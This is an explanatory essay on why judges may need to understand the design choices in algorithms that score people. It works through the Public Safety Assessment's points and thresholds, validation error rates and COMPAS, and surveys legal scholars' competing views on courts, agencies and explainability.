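# Why judges need to understand algorithmic design choices

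## How a decision algorithm is built and how it reaches a court

Algorithms that score, rank or select people now appear in many kinds of court case, from bail hearings to lawsuits over hiring. Some legal scholars hold that judges must understand how developers build these systems. They argue that developers make value judgements when they choose what to predict, what to optimise and which errors to tolerate, and that the law may reserve those judgements for a judge, a legislature or an agency. Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar (2024) defend this position in *Deconstructing Design Decisions* and extend it to cases that do not seem to concern technology.

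In this debate, a design choice is a decision that a system's builders could have made differently and that changes the system's results. Such choices are easier to see in a very simple tool than in an elaborate one.

### Building a score for missed court dates

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a risk assessment tool, which scores how likely a person is to do something, such as miss a court date. American judges use it shortly after an arrest, when they decide whether to release the defendant until trial and on what conditions. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed it, and hundreds of localities in at least 26 states have adopted it, according to Zottola, Desmarais and Chen (2025), in *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota*. It produces separate scores for new arrest, new violent arrest and failure to appear in court, and the failure-to-appear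 score is simple enough to work out by hand.

The PSA's developers first had to choose a target variable, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. Before trial, courts worry about flight and deliberate absence, as Selbst and colleagues point out, but court databases seldom record motives. The developers therefore used failure to appear, which courts do record. APPR, the organisation that supports the tool's users, defines this in its guide *How the PSA Works* as a missed pretrial hearing to which the court responds with a warrant or a similar order. This outcome is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what courts care about. It includes both defendants who fled the state and defendants who mixed up the dates, provided the court issued a warrant.

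Coding rules also affect the measured rate of missed court dates. *A Bayesian Model of Cash Bail Decisions* (2021) counts a missed date only where the docket shows both a sanction, such as revoked bail or a bench warrant, and an explicit note of the reason. The resulting rates are about 5 to 6 per cent, compared with 6 to 26 per cent in earlier bail studies. The populations also differed, so the coding rule can explain only part of the gap. The researchers who built the PSA fixed its definition of a missed date, and the Arizona Judicial Branch's *PSA Scoring Manual* (2022) requires jurisdictions to keep the original definitions of both inputs and outcomes.

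The developers then gathered records of about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions, according to APPR, though an early fact sheet, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), gives 1.5 million. Even a large dataset lacks some outcomes, because only defendants whom a judge released could miss a court date. Developers therefore typically leave detained defendants out of the training data, as Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) explain in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*. For kinds of defendant whom judges never released, developers must either extrapolate from the people who were released or assume that the earlier judges were right.

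The developers picked four inputs from these records for the failure-to-appear score: whether the defendant had another charge pending, whether they had any earlier conviction, how many court dates they had missed in the past two years, and whether they had missed any before that. They left out race, ethnicity and geography. They also designed the tool so that staff could complete it from court records without an interview, so it can't consider whether a defendant has a job, a car or a sick child. Some choices of input have little to do with accuracy. Mitchell and colleagues describe a pretrial tool whose developers stopped counting missed court dates after a set time because they thought it unfair to hold them against a defendant forever.

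Training settles how much each input counts. The developer specifies an objective function, the quantity that the computer is to make as large or as small as possible, and the computer searches for the weights that do best on it. The PSA's weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard statistical technique, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*. With x₁ to x₄ standing for the inputs, such a model puts the probability of a missed date at

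p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + b₄x₄))

and the fitting procedure finds the values of b that maximise a sum over all past cases: log p for each defendant who missed court, log(1 − p) for each who did not. The sum grows when the model gives a high probability to what actually happened. In its ordinary form every case counts equally, whatever the charge and whatever the reason for the absence.

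The developers then seem to have rounded the results to whole numbers to make scoring easy. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) lists the points: a pending charge adds 1, an earlier conviction 1, an older missed court date 1, a single recent missed date 2, and two or more recent ones 4. The total runs from 0 to 7 and converts to a score from 1 to 6. Totals of 3 and 4 both give a score of 4, and totals of 5 and 6 both give a score of 5.

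To turn a score into a recommendation, someone has to set a threshold, the level at which a person counts as high risk. Under the rule that Ben-Michael and colleagues studied in Dane County, Wisconsin, which the county has since changed, the recommendation was cash bail if either the failure-to-appear score or the new-arrest score reached 5. Otherwise it was a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without paying first. Suppose a 30-year-old faces a non-violent charge, has another charge pending and one earlier misdemeanour conviction, and missed one court date last year. For the failure-to-appear score, the pending charge and the conviction add 1 point each and the missed date adds 2. The total of 4 points converts to a score of 4, so the recommendation is a signature bond. If the defendant missed two dates last year, those add 4 points instead of 2. The total of 6 converts to a score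 of 5, and the recommendation becomes cash bail. The new-arrest score is 4 in both cases, so the second missed date alone changes the recommendation.

A threshold implies a ratio between the harms of two errors. Let *a* be the harm of flagging someone who would have come to court, and *b* the harm of not flagging someone who stays away. If a person's probability of absence is *p*, flagging has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*a* and not flagging has an expected harm of *pb*, so flagging does less expected harm whenever *p* is above *a*/(*a* + *b*). If the two harms are equal, the cut-off is one half, the standard result in the textbook chapter *Classification*. If a wrongful flag is four times as bad as a missed absentee, the cut-off rises to 0.8, and if a missed absentee is four times as bad, it drops to 0.2. A county that picks a cut-off of 5 implies a range for this ratio, even if it has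 never discussed one.

With the PSA, local officials make this choice. APPR tells each jurisdiction to write its own matrix matching scores to release conditions before it starts using the tool. In New Orleans, the court's judicial officers and local stakeholders developed the matrix, according to the Orleans Parish Criminal District Court's *Public Safety Assessment Bench Card* (2024). Judges therefore sometimes make the choice that the scholars attribute to developers, though a judge who later reads a score may not have helped develop the matrix. With other tools, the developer sets the cut-off.

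### Checking the score against what happened

A validation study tests how well a tool predicts outcomes in a given population. Courts and counties usually leave this to outside researchers. Zottola and colleagues examined 4,570 cases from Pennington County, South Dakota, in which a judge or the jail had released the defendant without bail between 2018 and 2021. Defendants missed a court date in 37 per cent of these cases. The share of a group for whom the predicted outcome occurs, here 37 per cent, is called the base rate.

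Suppose the county had flagged everyone with a failure-to-appear score of 5 or 6. The grid below, which statisticians call a confusion table, gives the approximate results per 100 cases, based on the study's percentages.

| | Missed a court date | No missed date on record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (score 5–6) | 16 | 22 | 38 |
| Not flagged (score 1–4) | 21 | 41 | 62 |
| Total | 37 | 63 | 100 |

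The false positive rate is the share of people wrongly flagged among those for whom the outcome does not occur, which here is 22 out of 63, or 35 per cent. The false negative rate is the share not flagged among those for whom it does occur, which is 21 out of 37, or 57 per cent. Of the 38 people flagged, 16 are flagged correctly, or 42 per cent. The 22 people wrongly flagged are 35 per cent of those with no missed date and 58 per cent of those flagged, so opposing lawyers could each cite a different figure and both be reading the table correctly.

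Moving the threshold changes the number of each type of error without changing the model. If the county flagged only scores of 6, there would be about 8 correct flags and 11 false ones. The false positive rate would fall by half, to about 17 per cent, and the false negative rate would rise to nearly 80 per cent.

The score identified 16 of the 37 people who missed court, while flagging the same number of people, 38, at random would have identified about 14. Zottola and colleagues use a measure of accuracy that does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who missed court had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A coin flip gives 0.5. The Pennington result was below 0.55, which they class as poor, and they advise the county not to base release conditions on this score. The score had been rated fair to excellent in a dozen earlier validations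 elsewhere.

The county's software may be part of the reason. It let staff record only the first thing that went wrong, so a defendant who was rearrested before the next hearing was recorded as not having missed one. Rearrests made up another 37 per cent of cases, and many people in the right-hand column may never have had the chance to miss a date. Even so, local figures can differ widely. The Boone County Adult Court Services' *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix (RCM)* puts a defendant with the lowest score at 90 per cent likely to appear, while the corresponding figure in Pennington County was 67 per cent.

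An analyst can also compute such figures separately for different groups. A fairness metric is a statistical test of whether a system treats groups alike in some stated respect. Predictive parity, for instance, requires that flagged people have the outcome equally often in each group. Calibration applies the same requirement to every score, so people who score a 4 must have the same observed rate of missed court dates in every group.

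More people become involved once a tool is deployed. *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (Faddoul, Ruhrmann and Lee, 2020) describes how court staff in San Francisco enter the inputs, sometimes with mistakes, before the software computes the scores and the judge decides. Court administrators determine when the judge sees the result and what else is in the file. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) examines Utah counties where judges made the first release decision without a hearing or argument from counsel. The judges had the charges, the officer's sworn account of the arrest, any criminal history they chose to look up and, in some cases, the PSA report. As Imai and colleagues describe it, that report lists the scores, the inputs behind them and the recommendation, but not error rates.

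### COMPAS and language models

The PSA is free and its points are public. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial product of Northpointe, now called equivant, and its development began in 1998. It scores the risk of reoffending from answers to a series of questions, none of them about race, and officials in many states use it for bail, sentencing and parole, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*. One version, a scale for pretrial release, is based on data from 2,831 felony defendants in a study in a single Michigan county, according to Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019). The company provides little documentation of how COMPAS works, but researchers who tried to reconstruct its method found something close to a weighted sum. COMPAS was the tool at issue in *State v. Loomis*,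 a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court decision on risk scores at sentencing. The same year, the news organisation ProPublica began a dispute over the tool's errors for Black and white defendants.

Most risk assessment tools in use rely on old-fashioned statistics of this sort. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one working example of more advanced machine learning in the field, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Large language models, which can summarise documents or draft text for lawyers and court staff, work differently. Their developers first train them to continue text, and their output is usually prose rather than a number tied to one recorded outcome. There may be no threshold to adjust, and often no later event to record in a confusion table, since no docket entry will show whether a summary was right. However, if an employer uses a language model to score job applicants, the questions about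 target, threshold and error apply again.

### Three routes into court

When a court uses the tool itself, it most often does so at the first hearing after arrest or at sentencing, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). At sentencing, the score may be included in the presentence report, the background file that corrections staff prepare for the judge. The Michigan Department of Corrections' *Administration and Use of COMPAS in the Presentence Investigation Report* (2017) is a manual for this practice. The judge has to decide how much weight the score deserves under local law. In bail decisions, judges in many states weigh both the risk that a defendant will miss court and the risk of new crime, while the statutes in other states, including New York, address only the risk of missing court. A recommendation that blends scores for the two risks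 therefore fits one state's law better than another's.

An algorithm can also reach a court because a party to the case used it, such as an employer sifting applicants, a bank granting loans, or an agency allotting benefits. The judge then has to rule on that party's conduct, and the company that designed the software may not be in the courtroom. Much of the American law here concerns disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral practice falls more heavily on a protected group. Such a practice is unlawful unless justified. Even a justified practice can fail if there is a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that would serve the defendant's purpose with less disparate impact. Using a different target variable or threshold might be such an alternative.

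Software can also produce evidence, as when a program interprets a DNA sample or a breath-test machine reports a driver's alcohol level. The output concerns a past fact, and the parties argue mostly about whether it is reliable and whether the defence may see the source code. Several state courts have refused such access. Developers make design choices in these programs too, but the programs do not rank people by what they might do. People disagree most about who should make value judgements when a system scores or selects people.

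## The case that courts must examine design choices

Selbst and colleagues want courts to ask, in any case that involves an algorithm or a similar technology, what other designs its makers could have chosen. Their argument starts from abstraction, a technique often taught in a student's first computer science class. A programmer describes part of a system solely by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them. People who use that part can then ignore how it works inside, and the person who built it can ignore what they use it for. Complex software would be almost impossible to build without this technique.

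### Boundaries and blame

The simplest example in the article is code that squares a whole number. One programmer might multiply the number by itself, while another might use repeated addition, so that 3 squared becomes 3 + 3 + 3. Both versions give 9, and users can ignore the difference. The choice matters only when someone enters a number that isn't whole. Given 3.5, the first version returns 12.25, but the second may add 3.5 three times and return 10.5. The programmer can reply that the code was for whole numbers, so the mistake is the user's.

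The definition of the product matters more for a coffee machine. The manufacturer is responsible for a bad grind if the machine has a built-in grinder, but the user is responsible if it takes ground coffee. A user who pours in tap water can't complain about the taste if the instructions call for filtered water, but perhaps he can if they just call for water. By deciding what counts as the product, the designer also suggests who should answer for which failures and what a user needs to know.

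Designers seldom have liability in mind when their choices divide responsibility between a tool and its users. They are thinking about efficiency, sales, or reusing components. The popular software package scikit-learn, for instance, builds predictive models from whatever training data a programmer supplies and treats that data as correct, so the programmer must check it. Similarly, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will miss court for any reason leaves the judge to work out whether the absence would be deliberate. Selbst and colleagues stress that these divisions of responsibility follow from the technical arrangement, whatever its designers intended.

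### How the choices drop out of sight

Once a technology works reliably, people stop asking how it works and look only at its inputs and outputs. The sociologist Bruno Latour called this blackboxing.

An amusement park, a bank and an airport security agency, for example, might all match faces against a database. The park's system has to handle face paint and hats. The bank can require a very close match, because a customer who fails can type in a PIN. The airport can make travellers stand inside a frame and check the result against a boarding pass. Selbst and colleagues suggest that people would think of these as three different technologies if developers had built the setting into each product. Because developers defined the task as matching faces, people speak of "facial recognition" and treat the setting as separate.

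By the time a dispute reaches a judge, a boundary that developers chose looks natural. Developers often leave no formal record of it, and the finished system seldom shows where they had a choice. The court has to decide who was at fault and what they could have foreseen. Those are legal questions, but the design already favours some answers. A judge who takes the design as given adopts those answers without noticing and gives them the court's authority.

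Danielle Citron warned in 2008 that handing policy decisions to programmers causes problems for the rule of law. Andrea Roth argued in 2017 that courts should scrutinise machines that help establish facts, because people design them and they can produce errors. Selbst and colleagues cite both and extend the concern to technologies that seem to have no legal effect.

Courts, however, often adopt positions without saying so. Judges in an adversarial system usually rule on what the parties dispute and accept the rest, so if neither side questions where a product begins and ends, a judge would ordinarily leave the matter alone. The case for treating technology differently depends on blackboxing, which means that the parties stay silent because they don't see that anyone had a choice. That explanation is plausible for a patient or a job applicant, but less so for a large company with its own engineers.

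### The tumour software

Selbst and colleagues use an invented lawsuit to show how a boundary can affect a verdict. Software that assesses an image of a tumour wrongly rates it as unlikely to be cancerous. A doctor relies on the result, and the patient dies after the cancer goes untreated. The patient's estate sues the doctor for negligence, so the court has to decide whether it was reasonable for her to rely on the software. To isolate that question, Selbst and colleagues leave the developer out of the suit and assume the software is accurate enough for a sensible doctor to use.

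The error occurred because the developers trained and tested the software on evenly lit images, but the doctor's image came from a room with a bright light. Test results are a good guide to later performance only if the new cases resemble the test cases, so the software's estimated accuracy was no guide to how it would perform on this image.

Even when the model, the image and the injury are the same, blame can depend on how the developer defined the input. If the developer had defined it as "uniformly lit images", the lighting would have been the doctor's responsibility, and the estate could say that she misused the tool. If the developer defined it simply as "images", the doctor can answer that she used the software as intended and had no reason to think that lighting mattered. Blame then shifts towards the developer, whom nobody has sued.

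The company could have chosen either definition without taking a view on medical responsibility. It might have accepted all images because that helped sales, or because nobody thought about lighting. It might have required even lighting because leaving hospitals to fix the lighting was cheaper than writing software to correct for it.

On this view, the court should decide for itself who should have dealt with the lighting. One approach in negligence law puts the burden on whoever could have prevented the harm more cheaply. Suppose even lighting costs each hospital $1,000, and making the software cope with any lighting costs the developer $150,000. If 100 hospitals use the software, they can solve the problem for a total of $100,000, less than the developer would spend. If 200 use it, the developer can solve it more cheaply. Neither the costs nor the number of hospitals depends on how the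 developer worded the definition.

The court might also find that AI errors are common enough that the doctor should have watched for them, even if she could not have predicted this one. Or it might clear her. Selbst and colleagues accept that she may well have acted reasonably and that understanding the design will not always change the result. They also admit that malpractice is an awkward example, because medical experts have traditionally set the standard of care. But by 2009, almost half of US states had adopted a general test of reasonable care.

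A judge might discover the lighting problem without any theory of abstraction by asking what instructions and warnings the doctor received. The theory is most useful when the developer gave none, because a court that looks only for a violated instruction would not find one and might look no further.

### Why courts seldom look

Selbst and colleagues give three reasons why most courts will not ask about design choices. First, courts have shown little interest in questioning a technology even when it is central to the case. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court treated the use of a risk assessment tool as the main issue, but it accepted the tool, COMPAS, as it stood. It ruled that a score must not determine the sentence, and it required future presentence reports to warn judges about the tool's limitations. Second, judges and jurors are lay people, who take familiar technology for granted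 as much as anyone else does. Third, judges who do think of asking often doubt that they could follow the answer. During argument in *Gill v. Whitford*, a case about partisan electoral maps, Chief Justice John Roberts said that because of his educational background, he saw the mathematics as "sociological gobbledygook".

*Loomis* may be weaker evidence of judicial indifference to design choices than has been suggested. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote in her concurrence, which Deeks quotes in *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), that the court repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS works and got few answers. Those judges may have needed better information more than persuasion that design matters.

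### Whether judges are equipped for the task

Selbst and colleagues argue that courts can't avoid examining design choices, because technology now turns up in every kind of case. They add that courts already examine these choices where the law plainly calls for it. Judges have no training in technology, and Selbst and colleagues agree that legislatures and agencies should be its main regulators.

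Their clearest example is products liability, the law on injuries caused by defective products. By one court's count in 2010, 35 of the 46 states that recognise strict liability for products judge a design at least partly by weighing its risks against its benefits. Some states also require the injured person to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. New Jersey broadly follows that rule, and its courts applied it in *Rider v. Township of Freehold*, where a driver died after a utility pole broke into the passenger compartment of his BMW. The plaintiff's experts explained that the car's front and rear subframes did not connect, leaving a structural gap, and that the floor was thin sheet metal. They described other designs that would have formed a protective cage. The jury awarded just under $7 million, and in 2008 an appeal court discussed the alternatives in detail.

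In copyright law, courts have had to decide where a system begins and ends. Aereo let subscribers watch broadcast television over the internet by assigning each viewer a separate dime-sized antenna. The company argued that it didn't need a licence because each transmission was private. It treated the single antenna as the system, comparing its service to selling rooftop antennas with very long cords. The television networks pointed to the whole board of antennas, which took in broadcasts and sent them to thousands of customers, much as a cable company does. In a similar case against another service, BarryDriller, a federal district court in California examined the technology and sided with the networks.

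Courts also analyze a program's design when one company accuses another of imitating its software without copying the code word for word. Under the test from *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), a court separates the program into levels of abstraction and sets aside the elements required by efficiency, compatibility or standard practice. It then compares what is left with the other company's program. To decide what to set aside, the judge has to consider what else the programmers could have written and why they chose what they did.

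These cases show that generalist judges can work with evidence about design, but they are weaker evidence that judges could do the same in a bail hearing. Selbst and colleagues attribute the difference to salience, meaning that judges examine design when they can see that it matters. But products liability law also requires the plaintiff to present an alternative design where that is part of the claim, and a verdict worth millions can pay for the experts. A defendant with a high risk score usually has no similar rule to rely on and much less money for experts. Selbst and colleagues concede that judges may find it impractical to analyse a tool during a single bail or sentencing decision, which they usually make quickly. They add that the same questions matter when officials decide whether to adopt the tool, which would move some of the work out of the courtroom.

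Selbst and colleagues leave aside the separate question of whether courts examine design well, and two of their examples ended badly from their point of view. In the 2014 Aereo case, the Supreme Court majority dismissed the technical differences as "behind-the-scenes" and ruled for the networks because the service resembled cable. In *Star Athletica* (2017), a case about cheerleading uniforms, the Court replaced the tests for protecting the design of useful objects with one that requires much less attention to how the object works.

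Patent law gives another reason for caution, even though it has a specialist appeals court, the Federal Circuit. According to the *Texas Law Review* essay *Design Problems*, the Federal Circuit made judges use narrow criteria for more than 40 years to decide whether a claimed design was obvious. The criteria had little connection with how designers work and almost always favoured the patent. The comparison with algorithmic design is loose, because design patents protect a product's appearance, but judges still applied a test about design for decades without learning much about design practice.

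Algorithms may be easier to examine than cars in one respect, because an expert can often rerun a model on the same past cases with a different threshold and count the errors. An expert can't repeat a fatal crash using a car with a stronger floor. Rerunning the model requires the data and a party willing to pay for the work.

Selbst and colleagues rely mainly on hypotheticals for the kinds of case they most want to change, including one about an employer who buys hiring software. These examples help identify questions a judge could ask, but they can't establish that courts would get good answers or make better rulings.

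### Explaining a model and justifying it

Deeks asks less of judges. She argues that they should demand explanations of algorithmic outputs and decide, case by case, what kind of explanation each setting requires. Their rulings would build up into a common law of "explainable AI", or methods that help people understand how a model reached its conclusion. Judges who use risk scores have their own reasons to ask for explanations, because statutes often require them to justify a sentence and an appeal court might reverse them for relying on a flawed tool.

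Some explanations concern one person. A defendant might learn whether the tool would still have rated him high risk if he were ten years older or had one fewer arrest. Other explanations cover the whole model, including its training data, its performance on new cases and its creators' intentions. Researchers can also build a simpler model that imitates the original. Deeks gives the example of researchers who used a decision tree to see how a model of diabetes risk weighed factors such as cholesterol and nicotine dependence. However, explaining a model may require developers to reveal trade secrets, and a model simple enough to explain may be less accurate.

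A year earlier, in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) had questioned how much such explanations can achieve. They distinguish inscrutable models, whose rules are too numerous or complex for a person to follow, from nonintuitive ones, whose rules people can follow but can't make sense of. Making a model less inscrutable may still leave it nonintuitive, and people then fall back on intuition to judge whether its rules are sound.

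Intuition works well in obvious cases but can fail in others. Researchers who inspected a model for predicting complications from pneumonia found that it associated asthma with a lower risk of death. Anyone who knew a little medicine could see that something was wrong. Patients with asthma had done better because they had gone to hospital sooner and received more intensive treatment. Selbst and Barocas point out that if the model had linked the outcome to skin cancer instead, even an expert might not have known how to interpret the link.

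People can fully understand a rule without knowing whether it is justified. Anyone can work out from the PSA's published points that, under Dane County's former rule, a second recent missed court date could move a defendant from a signature bond to cash bail. But nothing in the points shows why two missed dates should add 4 points, or why the cut-off should be 5.

The same gap appeared in New York, where officials used COMPAS for parole decisions. In the Washington Monthly in 2017, Rebecca Wexler described how a prisoner found someone whose answers matched his own except on question 19, which asks the evaluator whether the person appears to have "notable disciplinary issues". In another prisoner's reassessment, the answer to that one question changed from yes to no, and his score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale. Comparing the prisoners' scores showed how much the evaluator's impression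 mattered, but not why the designers had asked for it when the tool already counted each prisoner's official disciplinary record.

Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document their choices, including the options they rejected and their reasons. Parties to a lawsuit could then obtain the records and question the developers under oath. In their example, Black applicants sue a lender whose credit model uses social media data and has a disparate impact on them. When asked why social media activity should bear on credit, the engineer can only say that the two are correlated in the data. The records might show that her team also tested the model without the social media data and found a larger racial disparity. Or they might show that the team knew of more intuitive measures that worked equally well, but found them too expensive to collect. A court might well accept the first reason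 more readily than the second, although the model would be the same in both cases.

Deeks's position partly overlaps with this one, because the explanations of a whole model that she discusses can include what its creators intended and how they tested it. She mainly wants explanations to help judges find errors and bias, and to suit the people who will use them. Selbst and Barocas also want someone to compare the developers' reasons with the priorities set by law and policy. They accept that some models will be hard to judge even with full records. Their article covers only private companies and sets aside the due process questions that arise when a government uses an algorithm.

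## Rival views: test the results, or leave the values to public bodies

Many scholars agree that developers make important choices but doubt that judges need to understand those choices. Some think a court only needs to check what a tool predicts and how well it performs. Others think the choices are policy decisions that legislatures, agencies or affected communities should make before a case reaches a judge.

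### Testing a tool from outside

The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that algorithms can make discrimination easier to find, provided firms keep the right records. Discrimination by a person is hard to prove, they write, because a manager who turns down an applicant can give a false reason and may not know the true one. With an algorithm, an investigator who has those records can examine the choices of outcome, inputs and past cases separately, and rerun the program after changing one of them.

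Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020) argue again in *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* that an algorithm must be specified far more precisely than people can usually describe their own decisions, so investigators have more to examine. They also accept that current uses of algorithms can increase the risk of discrimination.

The PSA is a convenient example because the points it assigns to each factor are public. Anyone can invent a thousand defendants, add one missed court date to each record and count how many recommendations change. A magistrate can't decide the same case twice, because she would remember the first version. Researchers can give invented cases to a group of magistrates, but that won't reveal why one of them detained a particular person.

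Outside testers can see that something is wrong with a secret tool without opening the model. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, describes Retorio, a product that scores job candidates from video. When testers digitally added a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the candidate's face, the same video scored much higher.

The testers still had to think of checking whether a bookshelf affected the scores. Narayanan adds that companies selling hiring software like to advertise bias audits but, as far as he knows, have never let outsiders check whether the scores predict job performance. If a bookshelf raised scores equally for people of every race and sex, the product could pass a bias audit and still be useless. Testers find the kinds of fault they look for, so someone has to decide which faults matter.

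Estimates of a tool's benefits raise the same difficulty. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and two other researchers calculated that machine learning could cut the number of people jailed before trial by 42 per cent without an increase in crime. Strandburg, in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (2019), cites the figure as an example of people's hopes for such tools. The result is striking if crime is the harm to hold constant. But a legislature might also care about lost jobs or separated families, and testing the model can't determine how much weight those harms should get.

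Selbst and colleagues could add that testers usually accept the boundaries developers drew. For example, a court that asked only for test results on the tumour software might never have heard about the lighting.

### What the law already asks of agencies

In *Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot* (2017), Coglianese and Lehr argue that government use of AI fits well within existing American law. They develop the argument in detail in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019), where they consider a hard case in which an agency lets a machine-learning model make decisions on its own, although nobody can explain intuitively how the model combines its inputs. They conclude that the law would allow this because it has never required officials to explain fully how they reach a decision.

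What an agency must disclose depends on the legal claim against it. If someone claims its action is simply irrational, the agency needs only a conceivable reason for it. Coglianese and Lehr think naming the outcome variable and the objective function would be enough, since these show what the agency wanted and that the model's training served that goal.

Due process requires more when the agency decides an individual's case. The agency should also show the person the data it used about them, report how often the model is wrong on test cases, and provide evidence that the software ran correctly. Coglianese and Lehr compare this with a penalty for storing food at an unsafe temperature. The government would have to show that the thermometer was accurate and that the inspector used it properly.

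Courts can also strike down a federal agency's rules as "arbitrary and capricious". Coglianese and Lehr concede much here to those who think design choices involve values, writing that choosing an objective function and designing an algorithm "necessarily entail making tradeoffs that call for policy judgment". The agency must therefore disclose and justify its target and objective function, explain the trade-offs in terms its statute allows, and respond to meaningful public comments. It must also show that the algorithm works as intended.

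Selbst and Barocas worry about rules that people can follow but can't make sense of. Coglianese and Lehr reply that administrative law doesn't require agencies to show an intuitive or causal link between a particular input and a particular outcome, so a model that predicts well can be lawful without one.

They expect judges to defer to agencies on most technical matters, as a federal court did in *Alaska v. Lubchenco* (2011). The National Marine Fisheries Service had listed the beluga whales of Cook Inlet as endangered after running a population model more than 10,000 times. Alaska complained that the agency had never explained why it relied on one of the model's 31 versions. The court upheld the listing without asking why the models performed as well as they did, noting that nobody had proposed a more accurate method.

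The agency's preferred version put the risk of extinction at 1 per cent within 50 years, 26 per cent within 100 and 70 per cent within 300. Someone might see no emergency over 50 years but probably would over 300. Which period matters depends on how much weight the law gives to the distant future, which better modelling can't settle. A judge can defer to the agency's biologists on all three percentages and still ask who chose the time horizon. Judges have had more reason to ask such questions since *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes.

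Coglianese and Lehr worry less about trade secrets than many critics do. The target and the objective function express the government's own goal, so a vendor can't easily claim them as secrets, and a judge can inspect anything confidential in private. A Houston case shows that secrecy can still cause problems. The school district used a vendor's secret algorithm to rate teachers and dismiss those with poor ratings. In 2017 a federal judge rejected the teachers' claim that the policy was irrational, but allowed their claim of unfair procedure to go to trial. Without the equations and source code, he wrote, the scores would remain a "mysterious 'black box'". The district later settled and agreed to stop dismissing teachers mainly because of their scores.

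Coglianese has since become more optimistic. *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (2021) suggests that responsible use of machine learning might serve expertise and democratic accountability better than government does now. Part of the case for automation is that human officials also decide poorly. Coglianese and Lai, in *Assessing Automated Administration*, start from the well-documented errors and biases of officials, both alone and in groups.

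### Huq's right to a sound machine decision

European law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to certain important decisions made solely by automated processing. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Huq finds no general justification for such a right. He considers accuracy, the chance to take part and hear reasons, the need for individual treatment, and wider effects on society. Some of these concerns are serious, but in his view other measures, such as regular audits, would address them better.

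Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. He means that a tool must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's common standards of performance. His use of "well-calibrated" has little to do with statistical calibration. He leaves for later work what due process, privacy and equality would add.

The proposal would help someone like Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman Huq mentions, who was denied federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only after one official took the trouble to investigate. With a right to sound data, she would not have had to depend on that official's willingness to do so.

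It would help less when the data are correct and people disagree about the goal. An industry sets its own common standards, and these might allow the very trade-off that a claimant objects to. Huq partly anticipates this problem by limiting which decisions machines may make. He thinks they are suited to high-volume predictions with plenty of historical data, but not to decisions with an ethical or other normative element. He counts bail as a predictive task, but a bail tool also needs a threshold. A machine may be suited to making the prediction, but someone else has to weigh the two kinds of error and choose the threshold.

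Huq also sees some value in leaving the law's goals partly open. Developers must fully specify a supervised model's goal before training it, whereas a human judge can work with a vaguer instruction. This allows the law to adapt and limits how much lawmakers can settle in advance. He doesn't think this justifies an individual right to a human decision, because other institutions could provide the same flexibility.

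### Whether human and machine bias are alike

These arguments rely heavily on comparing machines with biased and inscrutable people. Lopes (2025), in *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*, accepts that judges are biased, citing research that found bias in how they set bail, assess witnesses and decide sentences. But she rejects the conclusion that a court loses nothing by relying on an equally flawed AI system.

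Her main reason comes from psychological research on how people judge legal procedures. In laboratory studies, John Thibaut and Laurens Walker found that participants considered outcomes fairer when they came from an adversarial process, which gives the parties more control over the evidence, than when they came from a process led by the court. This held whatever the outcome. According to the psychologist Tom Tyler, people want a chance to tell their side, an authority they can trust, respectful treatment and neutrality. Lopes argues that AI in courts can damage this sense of fairness in ways that a human judge does not.

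The PSA partly supports her argument. Staff don't interview the defendant, so he can't explain a missed court date before the software counts it. He can usually explain it to the judge afterwards, but in the Utah counties where judges first ruled without a hearing, he had to wait until after that ruling.

Much of this research measures how fair a procedure feels, and a courteous hearing can still end in a biased ruling. People may also prefer a machine in some settings. Huq mentions therapy chatbot users who found the chatbot easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged, and suggests that welfare claimants might feel the same about an automated interface. Lopes's argument explains why a court might refuse to replace a hearing with a score even if both produced the same number of errors, but it doesn't prove that judges decide more accurately than algorithms.

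Lopes also says that bias in an AI system is hard to detect, because it can come from associations that nobody knows about. Kleinberg and colleagues say that algorithms can make bias easier to detect. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because Kleinberg and colleagues have in mind an investigator who has the training data and permission to run tests, not a defendant who has only a printed score.

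### Buying software as making policy

Other scholars think the problem starts when a government buys the tool. After the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Eric Loomis, he asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case. In 2017 the federal government advised the Court not to take it. The government conceded that the use of gender in sentencing scores raises "a serious constitutional question", but said this was a poor case for deciding it because nobody was sure how COMPAS took gender into account. The Court declined to hear the appeal.

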